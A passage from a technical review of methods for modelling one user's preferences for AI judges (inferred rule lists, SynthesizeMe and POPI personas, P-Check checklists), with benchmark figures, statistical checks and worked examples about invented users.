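| Statement | Carpet (she chose A) | Phone (she chose B) | Care home (she chose A) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter-of-fact tone | A: for | B: for | Does not apply | 2 |
| Under 100 words | A: for | Does not apply | B: against | 0 |
| Exact figures | A: for | B: for | Does not apply | 2 |
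| Repair over replacement | Does not apply | B: for | Does not apply | 1 |
| Both sides of a personal decision | Does not apply | Does not apply | A: for | 1 |

The statement about length drops out because it is wrong as often as it is right. The statements about repairs and personal decisions stay, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Each has one vote, probably from the comparison that suggested it, and a statement written to explain a choice will nearly always agree with that choice.

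Unlike in PREDICT, an example that is irrelevant to a statement doesn't count against it, unless the statement falls below the 10% limit. If only two of Ruth's 30 comparisons involved personal decisions, the system would drop the last statement even if it was right both times.

"Does not apply" also covers two situations. A statement may fit both answers, as when both answers about the phone are under 100 words, or it may fit neither, as when neither answer about the carpet concerns a personal decision. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a later toolkit for measuring the traits of models, has separate votes for "both" and "neither".

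With the votes, Ruth could see which of her choices count against a statement. However, the result depends on which model votes. Clifford and colleagues had several models vote on the same rules. When two models both marked a rule as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. One model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5% of the time.

A list also doesn't specify what to do when its statements conflict. If Ruth's list kept the statement about length, a majority vote on the care home would be tied, as the weighted sum was. A rule that follows the statement with the best record would choose A, and an LLM judge could choose either response. Clifford and colleagues found that an LLM judge and a majority vote using the same list picked the same response in only 73.4% of held-out comparisons. They argue that some of a list's apparent accuracy therefore comes from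 the judge, which fills the gaps with its own preferences.

### One user's list against another's

Findeis and colleagues tested personal lists on two anonymous users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They picked users with different preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and one with 9, and inferred a list of three statements for each. GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the choices from these lists. The figures are averages over six runs.

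| What the judge had in its prompt | User A's 12 choices | User B's 9 choices |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own list | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| The other user's list | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| No list | 83.3% | 88.9% |

The judge did better with each user's own list than with the other user's, but only by a little over one choice. For user A, it got about 11 choices right with A's list and 10 with either B's list or none. For user B, it averaged 8.5 with B's list, 7.2 with A's and 8 with none.

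The experiment also had no held-out data. The system wrote each list from the same choices that it then used the list to reproduce. Findeis and colleagues accept this because they aimed to explain the recorded choices, which is reasonable, but the experiment therefore doesn't test whether a personal list predicts what its user will choose next.

The lists give some reason for doubt. User A's most accurate list favoured responses that avoid anachronisms, avoid unrelated commentary on exercise, and give context about the word "plagiarism". The prompt had asked for rules tied to the topic of each comparison, and such rules would be little use on another topic. User B's lists seem more likely to apply across topics. All three that the paper prints include avoiding abrupt or incomplete endings, although most readers would presumably want that too.

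User A's list also reproduced all 12 choices, which is suspicious. The judge was instructed to choose at random when no rule applied. If each of the three rules had settled one comparison and the judge had chosen at random in the other nine, the chance of matching all 12 would have been only 1 in 512. Either these rules apply much more widely than they seem to, or the judge relied on its own preferences, which already matched 10 of the 12 choices.

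A test on groups produced larger differences. In PRISM, people from one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and people from another had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The first group's list reproduced 77.2% of that group's 30 choices, while the second group's list reproduced 50.0% of them. On the second group's 80 choices, that group's own list reproduced 61.5% and the first group's list 37.9%. But the researchers had selected only comparisons in which Mistral won or Llama lost, so a list could score well by describing one model's style. The choices also weren't held out when the lists were generated.

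None of these tests included a persona paragraph written from the same choices, so they don't show whether separate statements predict better than connected prose.

### Accuracy on new choices

Held-out results exist for choices pooled from many people. Findeis and colleagues inferred five statements from 65 comparisons in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o predicted 68.5% of people's choices with the list and 72.6% without it. When the researchers reversed every choice, so that the "user" always preferred the less popular answer, accuracy was 66.4% with the list and 26.9% without it. A short list can override GPT-4o's default predictions, but it adds little when those predictions already match people's choices. Most real users probably fall between these extremes.

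In the reversed test, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 40.8% when the system picked statements at random instead of testing and filtering them. Verification added almost nothing in PROSE, probably because the model had already revised the statements several times. ICAI's candidates, by contrast, are first guesses, and since one prompt is used to generate rules that select bad responses, many of them favor the wrong response until the votes remove them.

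Follow-up work has mostly continued to use pooled data. On 500 held-out choices about harmful requests, Henneking and Beger's best version scored 60.75%, compared with 60.65% for the original. A list of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6%, so the relevant lists added only about four points. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin (2026) draws the candidate statements from a debate between simulated personas and reports better average predictions on creative writing.

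Clifford and colleagues found that a list of statements can fit new choices less well than the choices used to select it. They selected 30 statements for each of 18 combinations of model and data set, choosing those that made a majority vote most accurate. The vote matched 69.5% of the choices used for selection, but only 60.7% of new ones. ICAI+ reduced this loss, matching 70.2% of the old choices and 64.6% of the new ones. None of these follow-ups tested a list inferred for one person on that person's later choices.

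### How little ten choices can confirm

Personal lists are at particular risk of including statements that match someone's choices by chance. Suppose that Ruth has made ten comparisons and that a system keeps any statement that agrees with at least eight of them. The statement "prefers the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet" has nothing to do with her choices, so whether it agrees with each one is like a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of agreement and disagreement, 56 have at least eight agreements (45 have eight, 10 have nine and 1 has ten), so the statement passes by chance 5.5% of the time.

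With 20 independent candidates of this kind, about one false statement survives on average (20 × 0.055 = 1.1), and the chance of at least one is about two in three. With 100 candidates, the number Clifford and colleagues kept after clustering in the original method, five or six would survive. A smaller record is no better, since a statement agrees with at least six of seven comparisons by chance 6.25% of the time.

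The real risk is higher because each candidate statement almost certainly agrees with the comparison that suggested it. To reach eight out of ten, it needs to agree with only seven of the other nine, which happens by chance 9% of the time. ICAI takes the top n statements instead of setting a fixed pass mark, but a statement that scored well by chance can still displace a true one. A real preference that agrees with 80% of Ruth's choices in the long run would reach eight out of ten only 68% of the time.

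Testing fewer candidates makes a real preference more likely to pass. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false survivor below 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each may pass by chance only 0.25% of the time, so a statement must agree with all ten choices. With four candidates, agreeing with nine is enough. Ruth's real preference would pass the stricter test 11% of the time and the looser one 38%.

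Held-out comparisons help more if the user has made enough of them. Repeating the eight-out-of-ten test on ten new choices would cut the expected number of false survivors from 1.1 to 0.06. But Ruth would need to make 20 comparisons, which is more than many users provide. The statement describing her real preference would also have to pass both tests, which would happen less than half the time.

A third option is to use other people's choices to estimate how likely Ruth is to have a preference before she has made any choices herself. A statement is 6.9 times as likely to agree with eight of her ten choices if it describes a real preference that she follows 80% of the time as if it is unrelated to her choices. If one user in 20 has that preference, the eight agreements raise the probability that Ruth has it from 5% to 27%. If half of all users have it, they raise the probability from 50% to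 87%.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use other people's choices in a related way. They train a small neural network on pooled comparisons to find 32 recurring differences between responses, and a language model describes each difference in words. The system then uses a few of one person's choices to learn how much each difference matters to that person. This improved predictions of the same people's held-out choices, which is better evidence for personal statements than the two Chatbot Arena users provide. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which adapts a set of interpretable reward models to new preferences, reports strong results from five examples, with gains levelling off at about 100. But shared features may leave out a preference that only Ruth has.

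### Statements that pass the same test

More comparisons weed out statements that fit the data by luck, but they don't necessarily separate correlated statements. Suppose Daniel chooses the longer answer in nine comparisons out of ten, and the longer answer is always the more detailed one. "Prefers longer answers" and "prefers more detail" then receive identical votes, and a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would leave them tied. The difference matters when a model writes for Daniel, because the model can satisfy the first statement by padding.

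Something similar may have happened with AlpacaEval. The most accurate list for people's actual choices began with a preference for redundant information, followed by one for detailed information and context. Findeis and colleagues doubt that anyone consciously chose answers for their redundancy. In a separate study, they tested a nearly identical rule on all 648 comparisons. It applied to only 7.3% of them and matched people's choices in 44.7% of those cases. This isn't an exact retest because a different model applied the rule, and fewer than 50 comparisons were relevant. Still, the original rule may have passed by luck or because detailed answers also tend to repeat themselves.

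Findeis and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot show what caused the choices, and that quite different lists of statements may reproduce them equally well. To test Daniel's two statements separately, a system would have to show him a short, detailed answer next to a long, vague one.

Statistical control can help when the existing comparisons already include such pairs. Movva and colleagues estimate the effect of each feature while holding the difference in word count constant:

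P(a chosen over b) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z measures how much more of the feature response a has than response b, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. If β is still clearly different from zero, the feature predicts choices beyond what length explains. But the feature may be a proxy for something unmeasured, and Movva and colleagues do not call their features causes.

People can sometimes say what mattered to them. Movva and colleagues compared their features with annotators' written reasons for choosing a response. In 60.4% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the features on which the two responses differed most, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were inactive in that pair. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* collects this information by asking people which features they prefer as well as which option. For example, if someone picks a mushroom for its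 colour and shape, that suggests its weight doesn't matter to them.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses people's stated reasons to write principles for a shared constitution. Participants who rated the principles one at a time showed no significant preference between these and ICAI's, either for personal use or for governing AI. Those ratings measure whether people like a principle, so they don't show whether stated reasons would help a system tell Daniel's taste for detail from a taste for length.

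## The persona paragraph as the alternative: SynthesizeMe and POPI

Inverse Constitutional AI would drop Ruth's statement about length, which fits her choice about the carpet but not the one about the care home. A persona paragraph can keep the preference and add the exception and the reason for it: "Ruth wants short answers to practical questions, but when a decision affects her family she would rather hear the arguments than save time."

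A list can include conditions too, and one of Ruth's statements already applies only to personal decisions. But when two conditional statements apply at once, they don't settle which should count for more. For example, if Ruth asks which stairlift to buy for her father, the question is practical and also concerns her family. The reason given in the persona paragraph helps here, because choosing a stairlift involves few arguments that she would want to weigh.

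Prose can also suggest preferences that no comparison has revealed. Someone who reads that Ruth is "practical and thrifty" might guess she would consider a second-hand bicycle, though she has never asked about bicycles. The guess could be wrong, since she may repair things to avoid waste rather than to save money, and may be happy to pay for a new bicycle.

Research on simulating people gives mixed evidence that connected prose helps. According to *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), language models imitate the spread of human personalities better when their profiles are more detailed and realistic, and writing the profiles like a novel helps. But novelistic profiles also contain more detail, so the gain may not come from the form. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) kept the information the same. They gave three models survey data on 522 Korean adults,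 either as plain answers or as a biography, and had the models predict what each person would pay for a concert or an exhibition. The biography did not significantly improve the predictions. The data were self-reported facts and attitudes, so the result may not apply to inferred preferences, but it gives reason to doubt that connected prose helps by itself.

### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

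Language models can easily invent a reason for a choice. The method in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) has a model describe a user who would prefer the chosen response, and it can do the same for the rejected one. For Ruth's first comparison, a model could describe a busy person who wants numbered steps or an upset host who wants sympathy. SynthesizeMe, the system that Ryan and colleagues built, therefore keeps a reason only if it came with a correct prediction:

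1. A language model reads one of the user's comparisons without seeing the choice or knowing anything about the user. It suggests one to three things the user might prefer and predicts which response they chose.
2. The system discards the reasoning behind wrong predictions. It repeats the process ten times on random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of reasoning that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user, called validation comparisons.
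3. The model writes a persona from this reasoning and the comparisons.
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model predicts the choices again. The system tries ten sets of past comparisons as in-context examples and keeps the set that gives the best validation accuracy.

An LLM judge then reads the persona and the examples before it predicts a new choice.

The validation step has very little data. Ryan and colleagues use the first half of each user's comparisons for the reasoning, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for the final test. A user with seven comparisons has only one or two for validation. Several of the ten candidates will probably predict those correctly, so the choice between them is largely luck.

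The system may also favour ordinary preferences. In the first step the model has no information about the user, so it is more likely to be right when the user chooses what most people would. If it predicted that Ruth would prefer the effusive answer about her phone, it would be wrong and the system would discard its reasoning, even though her actual choice reveals more about her than a typical one would. The prompt can also include up to four comparisons without any reasoning, so some unusual choices may still reach the persona.

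SynthesizeMe checks the reasoning as a set before the model writes the persona, rather than testing each claim separately as Inverse Constitutional AI does. A false claim can therefore end up in the persona because the rest of the reasoning was useful.

### A running list against a persona

To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five comparisons and used GPT-4o-mini to remove prompts that leave little room for taste, such as a request to sort numbers. They also removed comparisons on which five language models all agreed. These filters took out the easy cases, so accuracy was bound to be low. The filtered set has 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22. The PRISM median overstates the evidence per person, because the median user had only five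 conversations and each produced several overlapping comparisons.

The "Memory" baseline imitates ChatGPT's memory feature by giving the judge the running list of insights from the user's past conversations. "Just Personas" gives the judge SynthesizeMe's persona without any examples. The table shows held-out accuracy for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Data and model | No profile | Running list | Persona |
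|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3B | 54.23% | 52.29% | 50.88% |
| Chatbot Arena, 8B | 53.70% | 58.10% | 57.39% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B | 56.69% | 57.57% | 53.70% |
| PRISM, 3B | 51.65% | 50.86% | 51.12% |
| PRISM, 8B | 52.80% | 54.17% | 53.66% |
| PRISM, 70B | 54.35% | 54.20% | 53.84% |

The list scored higher than the persona in five of the six tests, but mostly by very little. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 points for each Chatbot Arena score and ±1.25 points for each PRISM score, so even the largest gap, 3.87 points, could be due to chance. The Chatbot Arena percentages fit a total of 568 judgements (probably 284 comparisons, each shown in both orders), which would make the gap for the 8B model four judgements. If the two formats were equally good, one of them would still win at least five of six independent tests 22% of the time, and these tests are not independent because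 they share users.

The results don't show how the persona would compare with a list of the same preferences, because the two texts differ in more than form. The insights can record facts about the user, such as a hobby, as well as preferences. Each insight is one or two sentences long and may combine several points. The prompt for writing the insights includes a conversation but has no separate place for the response the user rejected, while the persona comes from reasoning about both the chosen and rejected responses. The list of insights also grows with every conversation.

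In four of the six tests, the judge did better with no profile than with the persona. Comparing two formats isn't very informative when neither reliably helps.

### What a better prompt and examples change

Which format did better depended on the instructions for writing the persona. Ryan and colleagues used an optimiser, a program that rewrites the instructions, tries different sample personas and measures how much the results improve the judge's predictions. When they gave the two smaller models a prompt developed with the 70B model, the persona overtook the list in all four tests. On Chatbot Arena it reached 54.75% with the 3B model and 59.15% with the 8B model, and on PRISM 52.21% and 54.95%. These leads are also within the margin of error, and the list's prompt was not tuned this way.

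Adding examples to the persona raised the 8B model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 59.15% to 61.62%. Examples without a persona gave 55.11%, so the persona seems to have helped this model. With the 70B model, the persona and examples together scored 61.97%, the same as examples alone. Ryan and colleagues suggest that examples convey nuances that personas miss. If so, a persona paragraph leaves out some of the detail that is supposed to be its advantage.

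The full method did better than a judge with no profile in 12 of 14 tests on newer models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, with a largest gain of 3.2 points. The two exceptions were the Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, which did slightly worse with it. Each additional comparison raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by almost 0.8 points. Still, reward models trained on many users' choices, with no personal information, reached 68 to 71% on Chatbot Arena and 62 to 64% on PRISM. Adding personas to them raised or lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

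Later tests by other researchers found little benefit. In tests by Ma and colleagues, SynthesizeMe scored 58 to 62% across three subject areas, only 0.7 to 1.5 points above a reward model without personal information. SynthesizeMe was designed for repeated choices, so they had to adapt it to their benchmark, which has one question per user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a judge picked the best of 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google. With SynthesizeMe's persona, the judge achieved only 1 to 2% of the possible improvement over random selection, and a judge without the persona did no worse. The measure was word overlap with a reference text, which may miss some of what a user would notice.

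### Ten personas for one user

Ryan and colleagues print the personas that ten models generated for the same PRISM user. In the 3B Llama model's persona, the user leans towards "comprehensive and considerate discussions" but may occasionally prefer more direct responses. In the 8B model's persona, the user puts practicality above elaborate detail but may occasionally prefer more detailed responses. The two personas describe opposite preferences, and each includes the other as an exception without specifying when it applies, so almost any choice the user makes would fit both.

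Gemini-2.5-Pro's persona is a better example of what prose can do. It describes a user who wants recipe details immediately, likes a warm and enthusiastic tone in conversations about a television series, and wants balanced answers about organised religion. Each preference has a condition that someone could check against the user's choices.

The same persona also shows a danger of letting a model go beyond the evidence. It describes a user who seeks "personalized and interactive responses", appreciates contemporary approaches, and is interested in art, social issues and "creating positive change". All of these ideas appear, often in the same words, in the optimised prompt that Ryan and colleagues developed with the 70B Llama model, so they probably came from that prompt rather than from the user. The prompt developed with the 8B model tells the model to imagine that it is a detective solving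 an eerie case. Its sample personas include "Alex", a 30-year-old, although choosing between two responses doesn't reveal anyone's name or age.

A persona also needn't be a paragraph. Qwen3-32B summarised this user's preferences as a numbered list of five items.

### POPI: training the model that writes the summary

SynthesizeMe tunes the prompt but leaves the model that writes the persona unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained the writer itself in POPI (2025, revised in 2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earn high rewards. *RLPF* (2024) had already applied this to summaries of users' activity, rewarding a summary that helped predict what the user would choose next. POPI instead rewards summaries that help a model write what the user prefers:

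1. The writer, a 3B Llama model, reads four or eight of a user's comparisons and produces eight different summaries.
2. A second copy of the model, the generator, takes another of the user's comparisons. It calculates how probable the chosen and rejected responses are, first without a summary and then with each of the eight.
3. A summary earns a higher reward the more it favours the chosen response over the rejected one.
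4. Training makes the writer more likely to produce summaries that beat the average of their group. A penalty keeps its writing close to the original model's.

For a prompt x, a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the reward for summary z is

R(z) = log σ(u(c) − u(r)), where u(y) = β · log(π(y given x and z) / π(y given x)).

Here π is the probability that the generator assigns to a response, and β is a scaling constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that a response now scores higher the more the summary raises its probability. A useless summary leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the chosen response has a 50% chance of being preferred and the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69. Suppose another summary raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 12 and lowers that of the rejected one by 8. With β at 0.1, the difference in scores is 2, the chance is 88% and the reward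 is −0.13.

Chen and colleagues tested POPI on three sets of simulated users. ELIX users want science explained at one of five levels, from elementary school to expert. Review users differ in whether they want positive reviews and how concise they want them. Roleplay users have detailed invented lives. Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons in which the summary shifts the generator towards the chosen response. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, given the user's true persona, picks the personalised text over text written without a profile. The generator had no extra training.

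| | Accuracy, untrained writer | Accuracy, trained writer | Win rate, untrained writer | Win rate, trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 55.6% | 71.5% | 47.4% | 63.8% |
| Review | 51.9% | 91.8% | 57.7% | 81.0% |
| Roleplay | 53.3% | 54.8% | 39.4% | 55.4% |

Training shortened the ELIX summaries from an average of 536 tokens to 53, but brevity doesn't explain their success. When Chen and colleagues prompted the untrained writer to be brief, its summaries averaged 79 tokens and the win rate stayed at 47.5%. The trained 3B writer also outperformed an untrained 90B one. When Chen and colleagues gave ELIX summaries from each to eight other language models, the average win rate was 70.8% with the 3B writer and 64.0% with the 90B one.

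These results suggest that written personas are weak partly because the models writing them weren't trained to do it. SynthesizeMe's low scores, and perhaps the small benefit of personas in Seo and Lee's comparison with checklists, may understate what a persona can do. However, the evidence comes from a single training run with simulated users, and it is strongest where users are simple, as in ELIX, where a short summary can identify which of five levels a user belongs to. Training barely improved accuracy on Roleplay, where users take much more to describe.

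AlignX, a data set of forum discussions, allows a rough comparison between a list and a summary of it. Each user has a handcrafted profile of 90 preference dimensions. Chen and colleagues put either this profile or the writer's summary of it into the generator's prompt. The table shows accuracy on one of the four test sets.

| What the generator read | Generator untrained | Generator trained on that kind of text |
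|---|---|---|
| The 90 dimensions | 52.0% | 74.4% |
| A summary by the untrained writer | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| A summary by the trained writer | 56.6% | 69.5% |

With an untrained generator, the untrained summary and the original dimensions were about equally useful, and the trained summary was better than either. Once the generator was trained, the original dimensions were the most useful. The same order appeared in the other three test sets, though some gaps were tiny. Training either model made more difference than choosing between dimensions and summary. The summaries had probably also lost information that a trained generator could use.

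### The summaries before and after training

For an ELIX user whose true persona was an elementary school child, the untrained writer's summary wrongly described someone who prefers formal, structured language and dislikes a conversational tone. After training, the summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", basic examples and an informal tone. For an expert, it specified technical accuracy, jargon and a professional tone.

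These improved summaries are short bulleted lists. The prompt specified a "concise and structured summary", and the writer used headings and numbered points even before training. POPI therefore shows that training improves written profiles, but it doesn't show whether paragraphs from a trained writer would work as well as lists from one. The compound-preference test in *PREDICT* doesn't settle this either, because its writer was untrained.

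The bullets are easy to read but not always to correct. The summary for a middle-school user included "Basic technical accuracy, but may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy", which contradicts itself. The reward measures whether a summary helps the generator, so training can leave a confused statement in place if the generator responds well to it.

In Roleplay, one user was a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who was interested in sustainability and liked detailed information. The trained summary mentioned none of this. It was written in the first person, like an assistant offering help with health, technology, travel and other topics. Chen and colleagues explain that when the comparisons contain little useful evidence, the penalty pulls the writer back towards its original behaviour. The Roleplay win rate still rose from 39.4% to 55.4%, though some of that gain may have come from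 removing misleading advice rather than from learning about the user.

Training can also make summaries leave out true preferences that are less useful for prediction. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect in a related system. When the system's reward depended on the probability of the correct answer, its summaries focused on the most decisive evidence, mainly the user's activities, and dropped subtler information. POPI's reward also uses probabilities, so its summaries could have similar gaps, which are harder for a user to spot than false preferences.

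The plain language of POPI's summaries also depends on how POPI is trained. Normally, POPI trains the writer first, with the generator fixed. When Chen and colleagues alternated between training the two, using 1B models on ELIX, the summaries grew from about 220 tokens to 2,050. With these summaries, the generator trained alongside the writer had a win rate of 54.6%, but an untrained generator had a win rate of 17.0%, far worse than with no summary.

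## Checklists and rubrics written for one user: P-Check and related tests

POPI writes one summary of a user and adds it to every prompt, which causes trouble when a preference depends on the question. Suppose Nadia has chosen between a short answer and a long one for ten questions. She chose the short answer for all five questions that asked for a fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and the long answer for all five that asked for an explanation, such as how vaccines work.

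| Statement | Comparisons it applies to | Choices it agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 10 | 5 |
| Prefers short answers to questions of fact | 5 | 5 |
| Prefers long answers to requests for an explanation | 5 | 5 |

All ten of Nadia's choices fit a length preference that depends on the type of question. A system that tested only "prefers short answers" would drop that statement and might conclude that she doesn't care about length.

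Adding conditions also makes it easier to fit a record by chance. There are 252 ways to pick five questions out of ten, and for any record of five short and five long choices, one of those picks contains exactly the questions where the user chose the short answer. A language model might notice, for example, that Nadia chose the short answer whenever her question mentioned a place. Each conditional statement also rests on only five comparisons, and an unrelated statement would agree with all five 1 time in 32.

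Two conditions can also apply at once, as they do when Ruth asks about a stairlift or Nadia asks why the sky is blue. Seo and Lee's system, P-Check, leaves it to a trained model to decide how to handle such cases. The model writes a new list of criteria for each question.

### How P-Check scores a response

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the user's past comparisons and describes their general preferences in prose.
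2. A checklist generator, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, reads this description and the current question. It writes a checklist and labels each item "essential", "important" or "optional".
3. An LLM judge gives each response a score from 1 to 10 on every item.
4. The system multiplies each score by the item's weight (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional) and adds up the results. It predicts that the user will choose the response with the higher total.

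P-Check therefore starts from something close to a persona paragraph and turns it into instructions for judging answers to one question. The total is a weighted sum, as in Ruth's example, but the items and their weights can change with every question. For example, a long answer could lose points when Nadia asks for a boiling point but gain them when she asks about vaccines.

The generator learns from examples of good checklists, which Seo and Lee produced from PRISM, using one group of users for training and another for testing. They gave GPT-4o-mini a user's description, a question, both responses and the user's choice between them. It wrote criteria that the chosen response met and the rejected one failed, worded as if they came from the description and the question alone. An 8B Llama judge then scored both responses with the checklist. If the chosen response didn't score higher, GPT-4o-mini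 tried again.

This check doesn't solve the attribution problem, because a checklist can reproduce the user's choice without giving the user's real reasons.

Training seems necessary because language models are poor at working out the right criteria on their own. Seo and Lee gave four models a user's history, a question and two checklists, one justifying the chosen response and the other the rejected one. The models picked the right checklist barely more often than chance, although judges can apply a correct checklist well.

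### How the weights are calculated

A checklist written from one pair of responses may mostly describe good answers in general. To find the items specific to the user, Seo and Lee add responses written for people with different tastes. They group the training users into ten clusters by their descriptions, then take the cluster farthest from the target user's and pick the three people in it whose preferences for this question differ most from the target user's. GPT-4o and a Qwen model write answers for these people. The answers should be competent but wrong for the target user, and Seo and Lee use them alongside the response the user actually rejected.

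Let C be the chosen response's total score on the checklist, and N the average total of the other responses. C₋ₖ and N₋ₖ are the same totals without item k. The item's saliency, which measures how much it helps to set the chosen response apart, is

saliency(k) = N₋ₖ / C₋ₖ − N / C.

In an invented example, Ruth asks about a washing machine that won't drain. The judge gives scores of 26 for C and 16 for N, so N / C is about 0.62.

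| Item | Chosen response | Average of the others | Ratio without the item | Saliency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the price of a repair | 9 | 3 | 13 / 17 = 0.76 | 0.15 | 82.5% |
| Has a matter-of-fact tone | 9 | 5 | 11 / 17 = 0.65 | 0.03 | 17.5% |
| Is easy to follow | 8 | 8 | 8 / 18 = 0.44 | −0.17 | 0% |

Negative values become zero, and the system rescales the rest to sum to 100%. The item about clarity gets no weight because every response is easy to follow, including those written for other people.

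An item gets a positive weight only if it separates the responses better than the checklist as a whole does. If the other responses averaged 6 on tone instead of 5, the tone item's weight would fall to zero, even though the chosen response would still lead by three points. The weights therefore rank the items within one checklist and don't measure how much Ruth cares about tone.

The system sorts the items from heaviest to lightest. Items that make up the first 40% of the total weight are labeled essential, those from there up to 90% are important, and the rest are optional. The generator learns to write these labels along with the items. An optional item still counts for 0.3 when P-Check scores a response, so a useless criterion loses influence but stays on the list, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI would drop it.

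Nobody asked the target users whether they disliked the extra responses, so Ruth might have been happy with one of them. Seo and Lee therefore use these responses only to set weights, not to suggest new criteria.

### Accuracy against personas, memory and trained models

The table shows held-out accuracy with 8B and 3B Llama judges. The checklist generator was trained only on PRISM, so Chatbot Arena and BESPOKE test whether it works on other data. Each answer in BESPOKE is rated from 1 to 5 on several aspects of personalization, and Seo and Lee treat the answer with the higher average as the chosen one.

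| Method | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 3B | BESPOKE, 8B | BESPOKE, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 52.8% | 51.7% | 53.6% | 52.2% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| Memory | 54.2% | 50.9% | 58.2% | 52.3% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 55.2% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Prose rationale | 55.5% | 53.4% | 55.8% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Reward model fine-tuned with SynthesizeMe | 62.7% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
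| P-Check | 65.1% | 60.9% | 61.6% | 55.0% | 75.5% | 62.4% |

P-Check averaged 63.6%, 10.4 points above the judge alone. Seo and Lee report this as a relative gain of 19.61%. Three other fine-tuned reward models averaged between 53.2% and 54.8%. P-Check came first in five of the six columns. In the sixth, PRISM with the smaller backbone, the fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe was slightly ahead. On PRISM, P-Check's lead over the persona and memory baselines is much larger than the margin of error. On Chatbot Arena, where the 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points, its lead over the best of those baselines could be due to chance.

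It isn't clear exactly what some of the baselines' prompts contained. Seo and Lee describe the memory baseline as the five past comparisons most similar to the current question, but its PRISM scores match those of the running list that Ryan and colleagues tested to two decimal places. Seo and Lee may have reused the earlier figures.

A good deal of the gain on PRISM may also not be personal, because a generator trained on hundreds of PRISM users can learn what people in that data set usually like. Ryan and colleagues' reward models had no information about the individual user, yet they were about as accurate as P-Check on PRISM, and those trained on Chatbot Arena were more accurate than P-Check on that data set. Giving the judge another user's checklist would show how much of the gain depends on using the right person's, but the ablations don't include this test.

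P-Check's accuracy stayed fairly stable for users with few recorded comparisons, while the other methods got worse. Seo and Lee take this as a sign that the generator can find the relevant criteria from little evidence. The same result would also occur if the checklists depended less on the user's history than the other methods do.

The largest gains are on BESPOKE, where the fine-tuned reward model did no better than guessing. BESPOKE's ratings cover depth, tone, style and how well an answer meets the user's need. Checklists often include items such as specific information and clear structure, so they may match these ratings partly by rewarding thorough answers.

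The checklist also made stronger judges more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 64.8% on PRISM, from 60.1% to 69.4% on Chatbot Arena and from 63.3% to 77.7% on BESPOKE. Five judges, from the 8B Llama to GPT-4o, scored between 52.8% and 59.8% on PRISM without a checklist and between 63.2% and 65.1% with one. Once the judge is good enough, accuracy seems to be limited by the quality of the checklist.

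Seo and Lee also measured text quality by having each method choose the best of ten drafts for BESPOKE users. Ordinary drafts by an 8B Llama scored 51.6 on the benchmark's own scale. Drafts chosen with SynthesizeMe scored 52.1, those chosen with the prose rationale scored 54.9, and those chosen with P-Check scored 59.8.

### What the list form contributes

P-Check's checklist differs from a persona in at least three ways. It is a list, it comes from a trained model, and it changes with the question. The closest control for the list form is the prose rationale, a free-form explanation written for each question by a model trained on the same descriptions, questions and choices. The next table starts with the 8B judge alone and moves towards the full system.

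| What the judge reads | PRISM | Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Prose rationale for the question | 55.5% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Checklist without saliency scoring | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% |
| Checklist with saliency scoring but no responses for other users | 63.5% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| Full P-Check | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |

Moving from a prose rationale to an unweighted checklist added 4.5 points on PRISM, 2.6 on Chatbot Arena and 5.3 on BESPOKE. This is some of the better evidence that separate criteria help prediction, but the step also changes how the judge works. With a rationale, the judge reads both responses and picks one, while with a checklist it scores each response on every item and the system adds up the scores. A judge that had to work through the rationale sentence by sentence might reduce the difference.

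Saliency scoring, including the responses for other users, added another 5.1, 3.1 and 8.8 points, so knowing which criteria matter helped at least as much as listing them. The exact weights given to the labels also affected accuracy. Seo and Lee tried 12 sets of weights on PRISM, and test accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 65.2%. They call the method robust to this setting, but the 4.1-point range is more than twice the 1.7 points that the responses for other users added on PRISM.

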